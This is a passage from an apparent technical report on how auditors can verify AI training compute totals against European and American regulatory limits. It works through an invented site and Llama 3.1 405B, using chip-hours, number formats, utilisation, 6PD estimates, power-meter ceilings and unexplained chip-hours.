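If the ceiling is below the limit, the chips cannot have exceeded the limit during the window, because no arrangement of jobs can make them run faster than their peak rate. The auditor needs only a reliable chip count, the dates and the datasheet, and can ignore the operator's account of what the chips did. To bound the cumulative total, the auditor still has to add the opening balance to the ceiling.

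A ceiling above the limit shows only that a breach was possible. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, the hypothetical site would have had to train one model on all its chips for 90 days at 79% utilisation. That is well above the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues describe as normal for language models, so a breach in 16-bit arithmetic looks very unlikely. The H100 can also calculate with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, which raises the ceiling to 2.52 × 10^26 FLOP. An ordinary utilisation of 40% would then be enough to reach 10^26.

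An auditor should therefore calculate the ceiling with the fastest number format the chips support, unless the operator can prove which format it used. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day window, this halves the largest H100 site that an auditor can clear from the ceiling alone, from about 13,000 chips to 6,500. The auditor should not lower the ceiling to match the clock speeds that chips sustain in practice, because those depend on the cooling, the power settings and the program, and a single test chip is weak evidence for 16,384 others. At 74% of the maximum clock, the hypothetical site's 16-bit ceiling would drop to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit.

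### The European Commission's examples

The annex to the guidelines works through two models with the hardware formula. The developer of the first, Model H, reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission takes a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes a utilisation of 50%:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.50 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

(The annex gives 6.5 × 10^23, apparently truncated rather than rounded.) The second, Model B, generates images and took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With a peak rate of 300 trillion FLOP/s and the same assumed utilisation, the result is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the annex gives as about 10^23.

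The Commission doesn't explain its 50% utilisation figure. The figure hardly matters for Model H, whose total stays above the 10^23 limit for general-purpose models unless utilisation was below 8%, but Model B's total drops below that limit at any utilisation under 46%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation fills its database of models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, so 50% is at the high end. Nvidia engineers found an average of only about 20% when they reviewed a group of the company's internal clusters over two weeks, though utilisation was reported for only a fifth of the work on those clusters.

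### Number formats

Developers can train a model with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can multiply more of them per second. The H100's peak rate is 989 trillion FLOP/s in the common 16-bit formats and 1,978 trillion in 8-bit. Since the EU counts every operation equally, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles its training compute if chip-hours and utilisation stay the same. M's total would then be 6.84 × 10^25 FLOP. The real gain is usually smaller. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues on the newer GB200, 8-bit multiplication of large matrices ran about 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit.

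The more common mistake is to take the peak rate H and the utilization U from different number formats. Suppose a chip performs 396 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 40% of its 16-bit peak and 20% of its 8-bit peak. The auditor gets the right total by multiplying either percentage by the peak it was calculated from. Using 20% with the 16-bit peak halves the total, and using 40% with the 8-bit peak doubles it.

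The utilisation percentage can be misleading because it can rise even when the chips compute no faster. In one of Nvidia's own training runs, 6,144 GB200 chips normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but the engineers switched them to 16-bit alone several times while looking for faults. The chips' output in FLOP/s stayed roughly constant, but utilisation rose because the peak rate in the denominator had fallen. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking for the FLOP/s that each chip achieved, H × U, which doesn't depend on the choice of peak. For M, this is 396 trillion FLOP/s.

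If only a utilisation is available for a run in mixed formats, the auditor needs a combined peak rate. Pedersen and colleagues calculate it from F, the FLOP performed in each format, and P, the peak rate of that format:

combined peak = (F₁ + F₂) / (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂)

If an H100 performs half its operations in 8-bit and half in 16-bit, the combined peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. The ordinary average of the two rates is 1,484 trillion, which is 12% too high, because the chip spends twice as long on the slower half. With the combined peak and a utilisation of 40%, M's total would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

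Two jobs sharing one chip are harder to separate. If a chip trains one model in 16-bit while serving another to users in 8-bit, its telemetry gives a single reading for both. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use the peak rate of the shortest format in such cases and accept an overestimate. They expect this to be rare in large training runs, which need most of the chip's memory.

### Datasheet figures that assume sparsity

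Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, which here means that half of the parameters in each small group are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but the figure still counts them. Most training doesn't use sparsity, so the right figure is half the printed one. An auditor who overlooked the footnote would put M at 6.84 × 10^25 FLOP.

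The mistake is easy to miss because 1,979 trillion is also the correct peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. An auditor who finds that number in a spreadsheet has to check the training configuration to tell whether it is right or off by a factor of two.

The lower figure seems better even for a run that uses sparsity, because Erben and colleagues count only operations on nonzero parameters, and the chip can't perform those faster than its ordinary peak rate.

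### Sites with several types of chip

For a site with several types of chip, the Commission calculates H as an average weighted by the number of chips of each type. This average is accurate if every type ran for the same time at the same utilisation. Run times differ when a site adds older chips for a short period, for example if 8,000 H100s train a model for 90 days and 8,000 A100s, each with a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, run for only the first 10 days.

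| Chip | Chip-hours (millions) | Peak rate (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17.28 | 989 | 2.46 × 10^25 |
| A100 | 1.92 | 312 | 0.09 × 10^25 |
| **Sum by type** | **19.20** | | **2.55 × 10^25** |
| Average weighted by chip count | 19.20 | 650.5 | 1.80 × 10^25 |

The average gives A100s and H100s equal weight because there are as many of each, but the A100s supplied only a tenth of the chip-hours. The resulting total is 29% too low. Developers can correct this by following the guidelines' instruction to apply the formula separately to each period in which the number of chips was constant and add the results. Recalculating H for each period gives 2.55 × 10^25 FLOP.

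Splitting the window doesn't help when the chip types differ in utilisation. If the H100s run at 45% and the A100s at 25% for the same number of hours, the average peak speed is 650.5 trillion FLOP/s and the average utilisation is 35%. Multiplying them gives 228 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 13% below the true average of 262 trillion. The averaged total is always too low when the faster chips also have higher utilisation. Calculating the FLOP for each type separately and adding the results avoids both errors. It requires no extra records, as long as the scheduler log shows which chips were allocated to each job.

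### Restarts and downtime

The utilisation figure has to be an average over the same hours as the chip-hours. Developers often quote utilisation during steady running, but the scheduler log also includes hours when training ran slowly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with Nvidia's B300 chips, gives both the steady and average figures for pre-training. Utilisation reached 21% in steady running but averaged 18% over all the training steps, because the run took time to get back to full speed after each restart. In a later phase with longer texts, it was only 13.7%. Applying 21% to all the chip-hours would overstate the FLOP for pre-training by 17% and for the later phase by about half.

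Even the 18% covers only the time when training steps were running, but the scheduler log also includes the hours between a crash and the next step. If M ran at 40% during its steps and the steps filled 95% of the hours it held its chips, the right utilisation is 38% and the total is 3.25 × 10^25. The auditor could instead keep the 40% and subtract the downtime from the chip-hours, but doing both would count the downtime twice.

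These errors mostly make the total too high, so an honest operator will want to correct them. Work lost in a crash makes the total too low if the operator calculates throughput only from the text that the final model learned from, so the auditor has to add that work back when checking an "at most" claim.

### Model utilisation and hardware utilisation

The chip counters and the training software can give different totals even when both are accurate, because chips often perform more operations than the model strictly needs. Most of the extra operations come from recalculating activations, the intermediate results the model produces as it processes text in the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, needs the activations again. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard them and recalculate them when needed.

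*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two measures. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations needed for one forward and one backward pass, however the developer runs them. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chip performs. Both divide by the same peak rate.

A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so a normal training step takes about three times as many as a forward pass alone. Recomputing everything adds another forward pass, which increases the total by about one-third. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP may therefore have executed 1.33 × 10^25. *MeCeFO* (2025), a paper on training through hardware faults, uses the same one-third estimate for the blocks that it recomputes.

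Padding can widen the gap. Chips multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill incomplete tiles with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that, for large matrices, this added 2% to 5% on average and 12% in the worst case. In the extreme case, full recomputation and the worst padding together would bring the executed figure to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Recomputation alone would give a lower figure.

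In most runs the gap can be much smaller. Korthikanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers can recompute only the activations that take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. For two of the largest models of the time, this selective method added 2.7% and 1.6% to the operations. When they trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, model utilisation was 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with the selective method.

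With the repeated operations included, hardware utilisation is about 56% in the first case and 55% in the second. The chip counters would have shown almost no difference between two runs that trained at very different speeds. An auditor with only counter readings needs the recomputation setting from the training configuration to convert them into model FLOP.

For M, the question is which of the two utilisations the 40% refers to.

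| If the 40% is | And M recomputed everything | FLOP the model needed | FLOP the chips executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model utilisation | Yes | 3.42 × 10^25 | 4.56 × 10^25 |
| Hardware utilisation | Yes | 2.56 × 10^25 | 3.42 × 10^25 |
| Either | No | 3.42 × 10^25 | 3.42 × 10^25 |

The third column gives the total to report under the European rules, which exclude recomputation. Excluding it can determine whether a model near a limit exceeds that limit. If the counters at a site record 1.2 × 10^25 executed FLOP for one model trained with full recomputation, the total without recomputation is 9.0 × 10^24, which is below the European limit.

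### One margin for the invented run

Some of these errors don't belong in a margin at all. Using the wrong number format or a sparse peak rate puts the total out by a factor of two, and calling it "3.42 × 10^25, or possibly twice that" would help nobody. The auditor has to settle such questions from the configuration first. Suppose that M's configuration shows 16-bit arithmetic and selective recomputation, and that all its chips are H100s. Suppose also that the operator took the 40% from experience with similar runs and never measured it. The remaining errors might look like this:

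| Source of error | Basis for the figure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Assumed mismatch between the scheduler log and the inventory | 2% |
| Utilisation in steady running | Epoch AI's typical range of 30% to 50% | 25% |
| Restarts and slow phases | The gap between 21% and 18% in the Beam report | 14% |
| Selective recomputation | The higher of the two figures from Korthikanti and colleagues | 3% |

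If the errors are independent and each size is a 95% range, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 25² + 14² + 3²) = 29%

M's total for the window is then between 2.4 and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just within the 30% margin in the rewritten claim. If all the errors went the same way, they would add up to 44%, so a verifier who suspects a common cause, such as an operator that habitually rounds in its own favour, should be slower to accept the 29%. A 29% margin is still far narrower than outsiders can achieve, since even the most reliable category of estimate in Epoch AI's database allows for an error of a factor of three.

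Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest one contributes most to the margin. A perfect inventory would leave the margin at 29%, and a perfect record of restarts would reduce it only to 25%. A throughput log for every hour in which M held its chips, checked against the chip counters, would help most, because it replaces the assumed utilisation and also covers the restarts. On the large jobs in Nvidia's comparison, the two readings typically differed by up to 12% of the utilisation. Replacing both the 25% utilisation error and the 14% restart error with a single 12% error reduces the margin to 13%.

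For a model whose training began in this window, the improvement changes little, since both ranges lie between the European and American limits. It matters more for a model that was partly trained before the window. If M had arrived with a verified opening balance of exactly 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would be 9.4 × 10^25. With a 29% margin on the window's share, the total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^26, so the auditor couldn't confirm that M was below the American limit. A 13% margin would lower the maximum to 9.9 × 10^25, which is low enough to confirm it.

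## Checking the figure against model size and power use

The total of 3.42 × 10^25 FLOP for model M depends on the operator's chip-hours and utilisation figure. An auditor can check it against a second estimate, based on the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and against a ceiling based on the site's electricity use. Both checks are much stronger when their inputs come from different records than the chip-hours.

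### Six operations per parameter per token

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a dense model is one that uses every parameter on every token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number derived from the text and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, it calculates how a change in that parameter would have changed the error, and it also passes the error back to the previous layer. Each of these takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total is:

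C ≈ 6PD

Many papers use N for the number of parameters, but here it stands for the number of chips. The European Commission calls this method the architecture-based approach. The estimate leaves out recomputed activations, as the European rules do, and a developer can calculate it before training starts.

Suppose M is a dense model with 400 billion parameters that processed 14.2 trillion tokens during the window. The formula gives 6 × 400 × 10^9 × 14.2 × 10^12 = 3.41 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the hardware figure because these invented inputs were chosen to match it.

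An auditor can also use the formula to check an opening balance. If a checkpoint has 800 billion parameters and its developer claims 8 × 10^25 FLOP of earlier training, it should have processed about 16.7 trillion tokens. The auditor can check that number against the training log without chip records from the earlier site.

### Checking the two inputs

An auditor who can inspect a checkpoint can count P directly, because the parameters are stored in tables of known dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of language models, gives the dimensions of its largest model, which has 126 layers. The model's attention tables, which relate tokens to one another, hold 71.9 billion parameters. Its feed-forward tables, which process each token separately, hold 329.8 billion, and two vocabulary tables hold another 4.2 billion. The total is 405.8 billion, which matches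 the model's name, Llama 3.1 405B.

Model names are a less reliable guide to parameter count for small models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Tri-7B with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but the paper reports 9.3 × 10^22. An exact parameter count of about 7.75 billion would explain the difference.

D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. If a developer trains three times on a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, D is 15 trillion. The auditor can calculate D by multiplying the number of training steps by the tokens in each step. Meta processed about 4 million tokens per step at first, then 8 million, then 16 million after the first 2.87 trillion tokens. At those rates, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 1.15 million steps, close to the 1.2 million in Meta's training schedule.

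Estimating D from the size of the text files is riskier because tokenizers split text differently. Meta's newer tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token and its older one 3.17, so an auditor who assumed the older one for a model trained with the newer one would overstate D by 24%.

### When the formula fails

| Case | What to count | Error from plain 6PD |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Only the parameters active for each token | Too high |
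| Long texts | 6PD plus the operations that compare tokens | Too low |
| Frozen layers | Four operations per frozen parameter, sometimes two | Too high |
| Many generated samples | Two more operations per parameter for each generated token | Too low |
| Parameters reused across an image | Every use of each parameter | Far too low |

For language models, the largest of these errors usually comes from counting all the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* correctly uses the active parameters and gets 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the European limit of 10^25. An auditor can work out only the total number of parameters from the size of a checkpoint, so they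 also need the setting for how many experts process each token.

Long texts add work that 6PD leaves out, because attention compares each token with others in the same text. Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), instructions for a speed test, includes a formula for the full count. In it, the comparisons add this many operations per token:

12 × layers × width × length of text in tokens

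The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B. At a length of 8,192 tokens, comparing tokens with one another adds 2.0 × 10^11 operations per token, or 8% of 6P. At 131,072 tokens, it adds 134%. Only half of this work is necessary, since a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. Nvidia's formula includes all of it, so for long texts the operator should state whether its figure includes the unnecessary half. Nvidia also uses 16 groups in one attention term where Meta's paper lists 8, which makes Nvidia's total about 1% too high.

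A frozen layer has parameters that stay fixed while the developer trains others. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter, because the chip doesn't have to calculate how to change it. If a developer adds 4 billion trainable parameters to 396 billion frozen ones and trains on 100 billion tokens, the total is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 2.4 × 10^23 from the plain formula. The count for a frozen parameter falls to two if no trainable layer comes before it, because the chip then doesn't have to propagate the error back that far.

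In reinforcement learning, the model may generate far more text than it trains on. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so the formula becomes:

C ≈ 6P × (tokens trained on) + 2P × (tokens generated)

Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3 used a related procedure. For each prompt, the model typically generated between 10 and 30 answers, and a reward model selected the best one for training. If the answers are equally long, generating ten of them takes 20P operations per token of the chosen answer, and training on that answer takes 6P. The plain formula would count only 23% of this work, or 9% with 30 answers, and it also omits the reward model's forward passes. The hardware formula would overstate the total if it applied the training utilisation to the hours spent generating answers, because chips usually reach a lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

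Image models often apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture. A filter with 1,000 parameters that runs at 10,000 positions takes 20 million operations in a forward pass, but the plain formula gives 2,000. For such models, Epoch AI counts connections, meaning each use of a parameter, instead of parameters.

Erben and colleagues suggest a more doubtful correction for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They reduce the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16 because a multiplication and addition in the ordinary design uses about 38 times as much energy as its BitNet equivalent. But this correction measures the energy saved, and the number of operations may have hardly changed. The correction would also conflict with the European rule that every floating-point operation counts equally. Their more general advice, to count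 the operations the model performs, is easier to defend.

### The two methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is no longer a leading model, but Meta published enough about it to calculate its training compute both ways. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1, rounds the training data to about 15 trillion tokens. The blogger aniketmi, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a summary with the same title as Meta's paper, gives the more precise figure of 15.6 trillion. The parameter formula then gives:

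6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

This figure matches the budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in Meta's paper. According to the model card, training took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43% depending on the stage, with 41% for the stage that used 16,384 chips on ordinary texts.

| Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 30.84 million chip-hours at the 16-bit peak rate | 1.10 × 10^26 |
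| × 41% utilisation | 4.50 × 10^25 |
| × 90% of the time spent on useful training | 4.05 × 10^25 |
| 6PD | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| 6PD plus comparisons between tokens | 4.07 × 10^25 |

Before any adjustment for lost time, the hardware figure is 19% higher than 6PD. Part of the gap comes from interruptions. Meta counted 466 in 54 days, 47 of them planned, and says useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the model card's chip-hours include the remaining time, the hardware figure could be as low as 4.05 × 10^25.

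The comparisons between tokens account for most of the remaining difference. About 800 billion of the tokens came from a stage with long texts. If those texts were all 131,072 tokens long and the others 8,192, counting only the necessary comparisons brings the parameter figure to 4.07 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues get 4.06 × 10^25 from their detailed calculation.

The final figures agree more closely than the inputs justify. If useful training filled 95% of the time, the hardware figure would be 4.28 × 10^25, and the gap would be 5%. The 15.6 trillion tokens also exclude fine-tuning, and Meta doesn't say how much of the chip time, if any, went into it.

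The two figures aren't independent either. Meta's percentages are model FLOP utilisation, which training software calculates from the tokens processed. Multiplying by the peak rate and the chip-seconds reverses that calculation and leaves the number of tokens times the operations per token. If a developer understated the parameter count P by a third, both figures would be a third too low and would still agree. Comparing them tests the hours and the token count but can't reveal a wrong P. To detect that error, the auditor has to count the parameters or take the utilisation from the chips' own counters.

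### How large a gap should prompt questions

Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference between the two methods' estimates as evidence of non-compliance. They note that even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two when outsiders must guess some inputs. A tenfold threshold may be sensible for accusing a developer, but it is much too lenient for deciding when to ask a question. M's operator could use the parameter formula to report 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European limit, and still be within a factor of ten of the hardware figure.

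An auditor with the operator's records can use a much smaller gap. The earlier error margin for M was 29% with an assumed utilisation and 13% with a measured one. If the parameter formula adds an independent error of 5%, the expected gap is up to about 29% in the first case and 14% in the second. These thresholds seem reasonable after the corrections above:

| Gap, as a share of the smaller figure | What the auditor should do |
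|---|---|
| Under 15% | Accept it, unless a target count lies between the two figures |
| 15% to 30% | Ask for measured utilisation and a record of downtime |
| Over 30% | Treat the claim as unsupported until the operator explains the gap |

Some gaps point to a particular mistake. A factor of two suggests that someone used the peak rate for the wrong number format or one that assumes sparsity. A gap of a third suggests recomputation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a training-time formula from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, that uses 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The extra two operations match the second forward pass in full recomputation, so a total based on that formula would be too high under European rules. A very large gap for a mixture-of-experts model probably means that someone used the total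 parameter count.

The direction of the gap can also suggest its cause. If the hardware figure is higher, some of the chip-hours may have gone to downtime, lost work or training that the operator didn't include in D. If the parameter figure is higher, the operator may have trained the model on some of the tokens at another site or left out some chip-hours.

A quicker test is to divide 6PD by the FLOP that the chips could have performed at their peak rate, which gives the implied utilisation. For M, this is 40%. If the operator had reported only half of M's tokens, it would have been 20%, which is still at the edge of the normal range. The test only catches impossible claims, so the auditor also needs a measured utilisation to compare with the implied one.

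Published speed tests give a ceiling on plausible token counts. In Nvidia's test, 576 H100s trained Llama 3.1 405B at about 205 tokens per chip per second in 16-bit arithmetic. M's average is 164. An operator that claimed 250 for a dense model of this size would have to explain why its figure was a fifth higher than Nvidia's. Using 8-bit arithmetic could explain the difference, since Nvidia's test ran at about 326 that way.

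### Estimating FLOP from power readings

The parameter formula requires information that many developers keep secret. In 2026 a researcher tested whether a verifier could estimate FLOP from a computer's power use and data traffic without seeing the training code. The computer had two Nvidia V100s, an older generation of AI chip, joined by a fast link. The estimator used the power each chip drew, the share of time its memory connection was active, and the bytes that crossed the link.

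The researcher wrote a program that trained small language models on random tokens and ran it in 91 configurations, which varied in model width, number of layers, text length and other settings. Three configurations kept the chips active less than 80% of the time, so the researcher dropped them because they were unlike serious training runs. The remaining 88 each ran ten times in 16-bit arithmetic. A software tool calculated the true total number of operations from the dimensions of every matrix multiplication.

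The first estimator was a linear formula:

FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for memory traffic − energy for link traffic − fixed overhead) / energy per FLOP

The energy parameters in this formula vary between chips, so the researcher fitted them to two-thirds of the configurations and tested the result on the remaining third. Repeating this with 200 random splits gave the following errors.

| Estimator | Median error | Approximate 95% range |
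|---|---|---|
| All three signals, linear formula | 15.1% | 44% |
| Power and memory | 15.1% | 44% |
| Power alone | 12.9% | 37% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% | 30% |

The last column is estimated from the median errors rather than taken from the experiment. It assumes normally distributed errors centred on zero, for which the 95% range is about 2.9 times the median error. The best estimator's median error of 10.4% shouldn't be compared directly with the 30% that the European Commission tolerates, because half of the configurations had larger errors than the median. On this assumption, the best estimator only just matches a 30% margin at 95% confidence, and the linear ones miss it.

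The linear formula worked better with power alone than with all three signals. One likely reason is that the memory reading shows whether the connection is active but gives little indication of how much data passes through it. The result is encouraging for auditors because a power meter is easier to install than equipment that measures traffic between chips. The neural network did better still, using all three signals, the duration of each run, and ratios between the readings.

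The estimates were much worse for workloads designed to mislead. The strongest attempt raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single configuration made the estimate 41% too low. In that case, the true total is 1.69 times the estimate, so an auditor allowing for an error that large could clear a model against the American limit of 10^26 only if the estimate were below 5.9 × 10^25. The researcher designed both the estimator and the attempts to mislead it, so a determined operator might be able to cause a larger error.

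### The earlier Jetson test and the problem of scale

The same researcher had first tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. That test used 21 configurations in 32-bit arithmetic, again divided at random 200 times, with 14 to fit the formula and 7 to test it. The mean error was 4.5%, with almost no average bias, but 59% of the divisions contained at least one configuration with an error above 10%. The test included no misleading workloads.

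The error grew when the researcher moved from one small computer to two datacenter chips. The comparison probably understates the change, because the 4.5% is a mean and a mean error is usually higher than a median. The second test also covered a much wider range of models, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the hardware.

A test on two V100s can't show how well the method would work at a large site. Each V100 held a complete copy of its model. M's parameters alone would take up 800 gigabytes in 16-bit form, ten times the memory of one H100, so the site has to split the model across chips and move much more data between them. The finding that link traffic adds nothing useful may not hold there. The V100s also had no format shorter than 16 bits, while newer chips can switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which changes the energy per operation.

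Fitting the formula would also be difficult. The operator would have to run workloads with known FLOP counts on the site's own chips, and the auditor would need to check that those workloads resembled the real training run. Random errors from thousands of chips would partly cancel out, but an error in the energy value for M would skew the estimate for every chip in the same direction.

Large sites also have power changes that a two-chip computer doesn't. Meta found that when its chips all waited for the same data or checkpoint, the datacenter's power use could swing by tens of megawatts. Training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day as midday heat slowed the chips. To account for these patterns, an estimator would need training data from a site of similar size, and no published test has used such data yet.

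### An energy ceiling for the site

An auditor who needs only an upper bound can avoid most of this fitting. The ceiling is:

maximum FLOP = energy used by the chips / lowest energy per FLOP

The energy figure has to come from a meter, because one calculated from chip-hours would repeat any error in them and so couldn't reveal it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare compute estimates with the energy figures that the AI Act requires from developers, but the Act accepts estimated energy as well as known energy. In Meta's model card, for example, the power figure is the H100's maximum of 700 watts, and the reported emissions are about 290 tonnes per million chip-hours for all three models, so Meta almost certainly calculated the emissions from the chip-hours.

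An H100 drawing 700 watts at its 16-bit peak rate uses 700 / (989 × 10^12) = 7.08 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP. Suppose the electricity meter at the invented site shows 36 gigawatt-hours for the 90 days. Some of that energy ran cooling and other building equipment, and some ran server parts such as fans and CPUs. Epoch AI puts a datacenter's total energy use at 1.08 times that of its computing equipment. It puts a server's power at 1.82 times that of its AI chips, based on an Nvidia server that is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and holds eight 700-watt H100s.

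| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Metered energy | 36.0 GWh |
| ÷ 1.08 for the building | 33.3 GWh |
| ÷ 1.82 for the rest of each server | 18.3 GWh, or 6.59 × 10^13 joules |
| ÷ 7.08 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP | **9.3 × 10^25 FLOP** |

This figure is lower than the chip-count ceiling of 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP and just below the American limit of 10^26 FLOP. If it were reliable, the auditor could conclude that no model had passed that limit from this site's 16-bit work alone.

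The ceiling from metered energy isn't reliable enough to clear the site, mainly because the 1.82 ratio of server power to chip power is based on the server's maximum rating. The server's other parts may draw much less in practice. If they drew half as much relative to the chips, the ratio would be 1.41 and the ceiling would be 1.2 × 10^26. If the auditor assumed that all 36 gigawatt-hours reached the chips, the ceiling would be 1.8 × 10^26, which is less useful than the one from the chip count. Under that assumption, the meter reading would have to be below 19.7 gigawatt-hours to clear the site. Separate meters for the chips or servers would remove most of this uncertainty.

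The ceiling also depends on the energy per FLOP, which halves in 8-bit arithmetic because the peak rate doubles at the same rated power. That doubles the ceiling in the table to 1.9 × 10^26. Chips may also use less energy per operation below full power, so 7.08 × 10^−13 joules isn't a guaranteed minimum even in 16-bit. Before treating the ceiling as a strict bound, an auditor should measure the energy per FLOP on the site's own chips at several power settings and use the lowest value.

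The ceiling is also a poor estimate of the FLOP actually performed, because chips draw power even while they wait for data or run below their peak rate. For Llama 3.1 405B, the chip-hours at 700 watts come to 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Dividing that by the minimum energy per FLOP gives a ceiling of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the 6PD figure.

The meter is more useful for finding chips missing from the inventory. With the same two factors, the invented site's 16,384 chips and their servers and cooling could use at most 48.7 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A reading of 60 gigawatt-hours would mean the building contained equipment the operator hadn't listed, or that its cooling was far less efficient than Epoch AI assumes.

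## Accounting for everything else the chips did

Model M used about two-thirds of the invented site's chip-hours. Even an accurate total for M does not cover the other third, in which the operator could have trained a second model or trained M further without logging it. An "at most" claim therefore depends on accounting for every chip at the site.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this approach for agreements between states. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

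### Calculating the unexplained compute

At the invented site, the calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the chips installed by the hours in the window. This gives 35.39 million chip-hours.
2. Subtract each use that the auditor has verified: 24.00 million for M, 8.00 million for inference and 2.00 million for idle chips. This leaves 1.39 million.
3. Convert the remainder to FLOP at the peak rate: 1.39 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 = 4.9 × 10^24.
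4. Compare the result with the room left under the limit.

Step 3 uses the peak rate because no record shows how heavily the unexplained chips were used. No record shows which number format they ran in either, so a cautious auditor would use the 8-bit peak and get 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1% below the European threshold of 10^25.

In step 4, the room left under the limit depends on which model the missing hours may have been used to train. An undeclared model trained from scratch would have started with the whole limit as room, so the site can't have trained such a model past 10^25 FLOP in this window. An undeclared model that arrived as a checkpoint could have had a large opening balance, and the site's own records can't rule that out.

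The room left for M is the limit minus M's highest plausible total. In the earlier example, with an opening balance of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and a 13% margin, that total was 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the unexplained hours also went into M, the total could be 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American limit. The auditor could clear M only if the operator explained all but about 380,000 chip-hours, roughly 1% of the site's total. If the missing work could have been in 8-bit, only half as many hours could be left unexplained.

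The result also depends on which uses the auditor accepts as verified.

| Verified uses | Chip-hours left (millions) | Most FLOP in 16-bit | Most FLOP in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.39 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| M | 11.39 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| M and inference | 3.39 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| M, inference and idle chips | 1.39 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |

If the only evidence that a chip was idle is that the scheduler assigned it no job, its idle hours are still unexplained. Counting those hours raises the unexplained remainder to 3.39 million hours. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) shows that real records can lack power data for unassigned chips. It uses data from TX-Gaia, a cluster with 448 V100 chips, where the power records cover only chips assigned to a job, so the researchers had to assume that every other chip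 drew 40 watts. For an audit, the operator should record power for unassigned chips too, since a chip that draws close to its idle power can't be doing much training.

The same data give some idea of how closely two sets of records can match. After the researchers corrected the time zone of the power readings, the number of chips with readings typically equalled the number that the scheduler had assigned. But in 10% of minutes, more than 14% of the assigned chips had no readings, so even an honest operator may have gaps to explain.

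### Adding remainders over windows and sites

A remainder too small to matter in one window can become significant when an auditor adds it to the remainders from other windows. The figures below use the 16-bit peak and assume that 3.9% of chip-hours are unexplained in every window, as at the invented site.

| Period and sites | Unexplained compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The invented site, one window | 4.9 × 10^24 |
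| The invented site, four windows | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Five such sites, four windows | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| One site with 100,000 H100s, one window | 3.0 × 10^25 |

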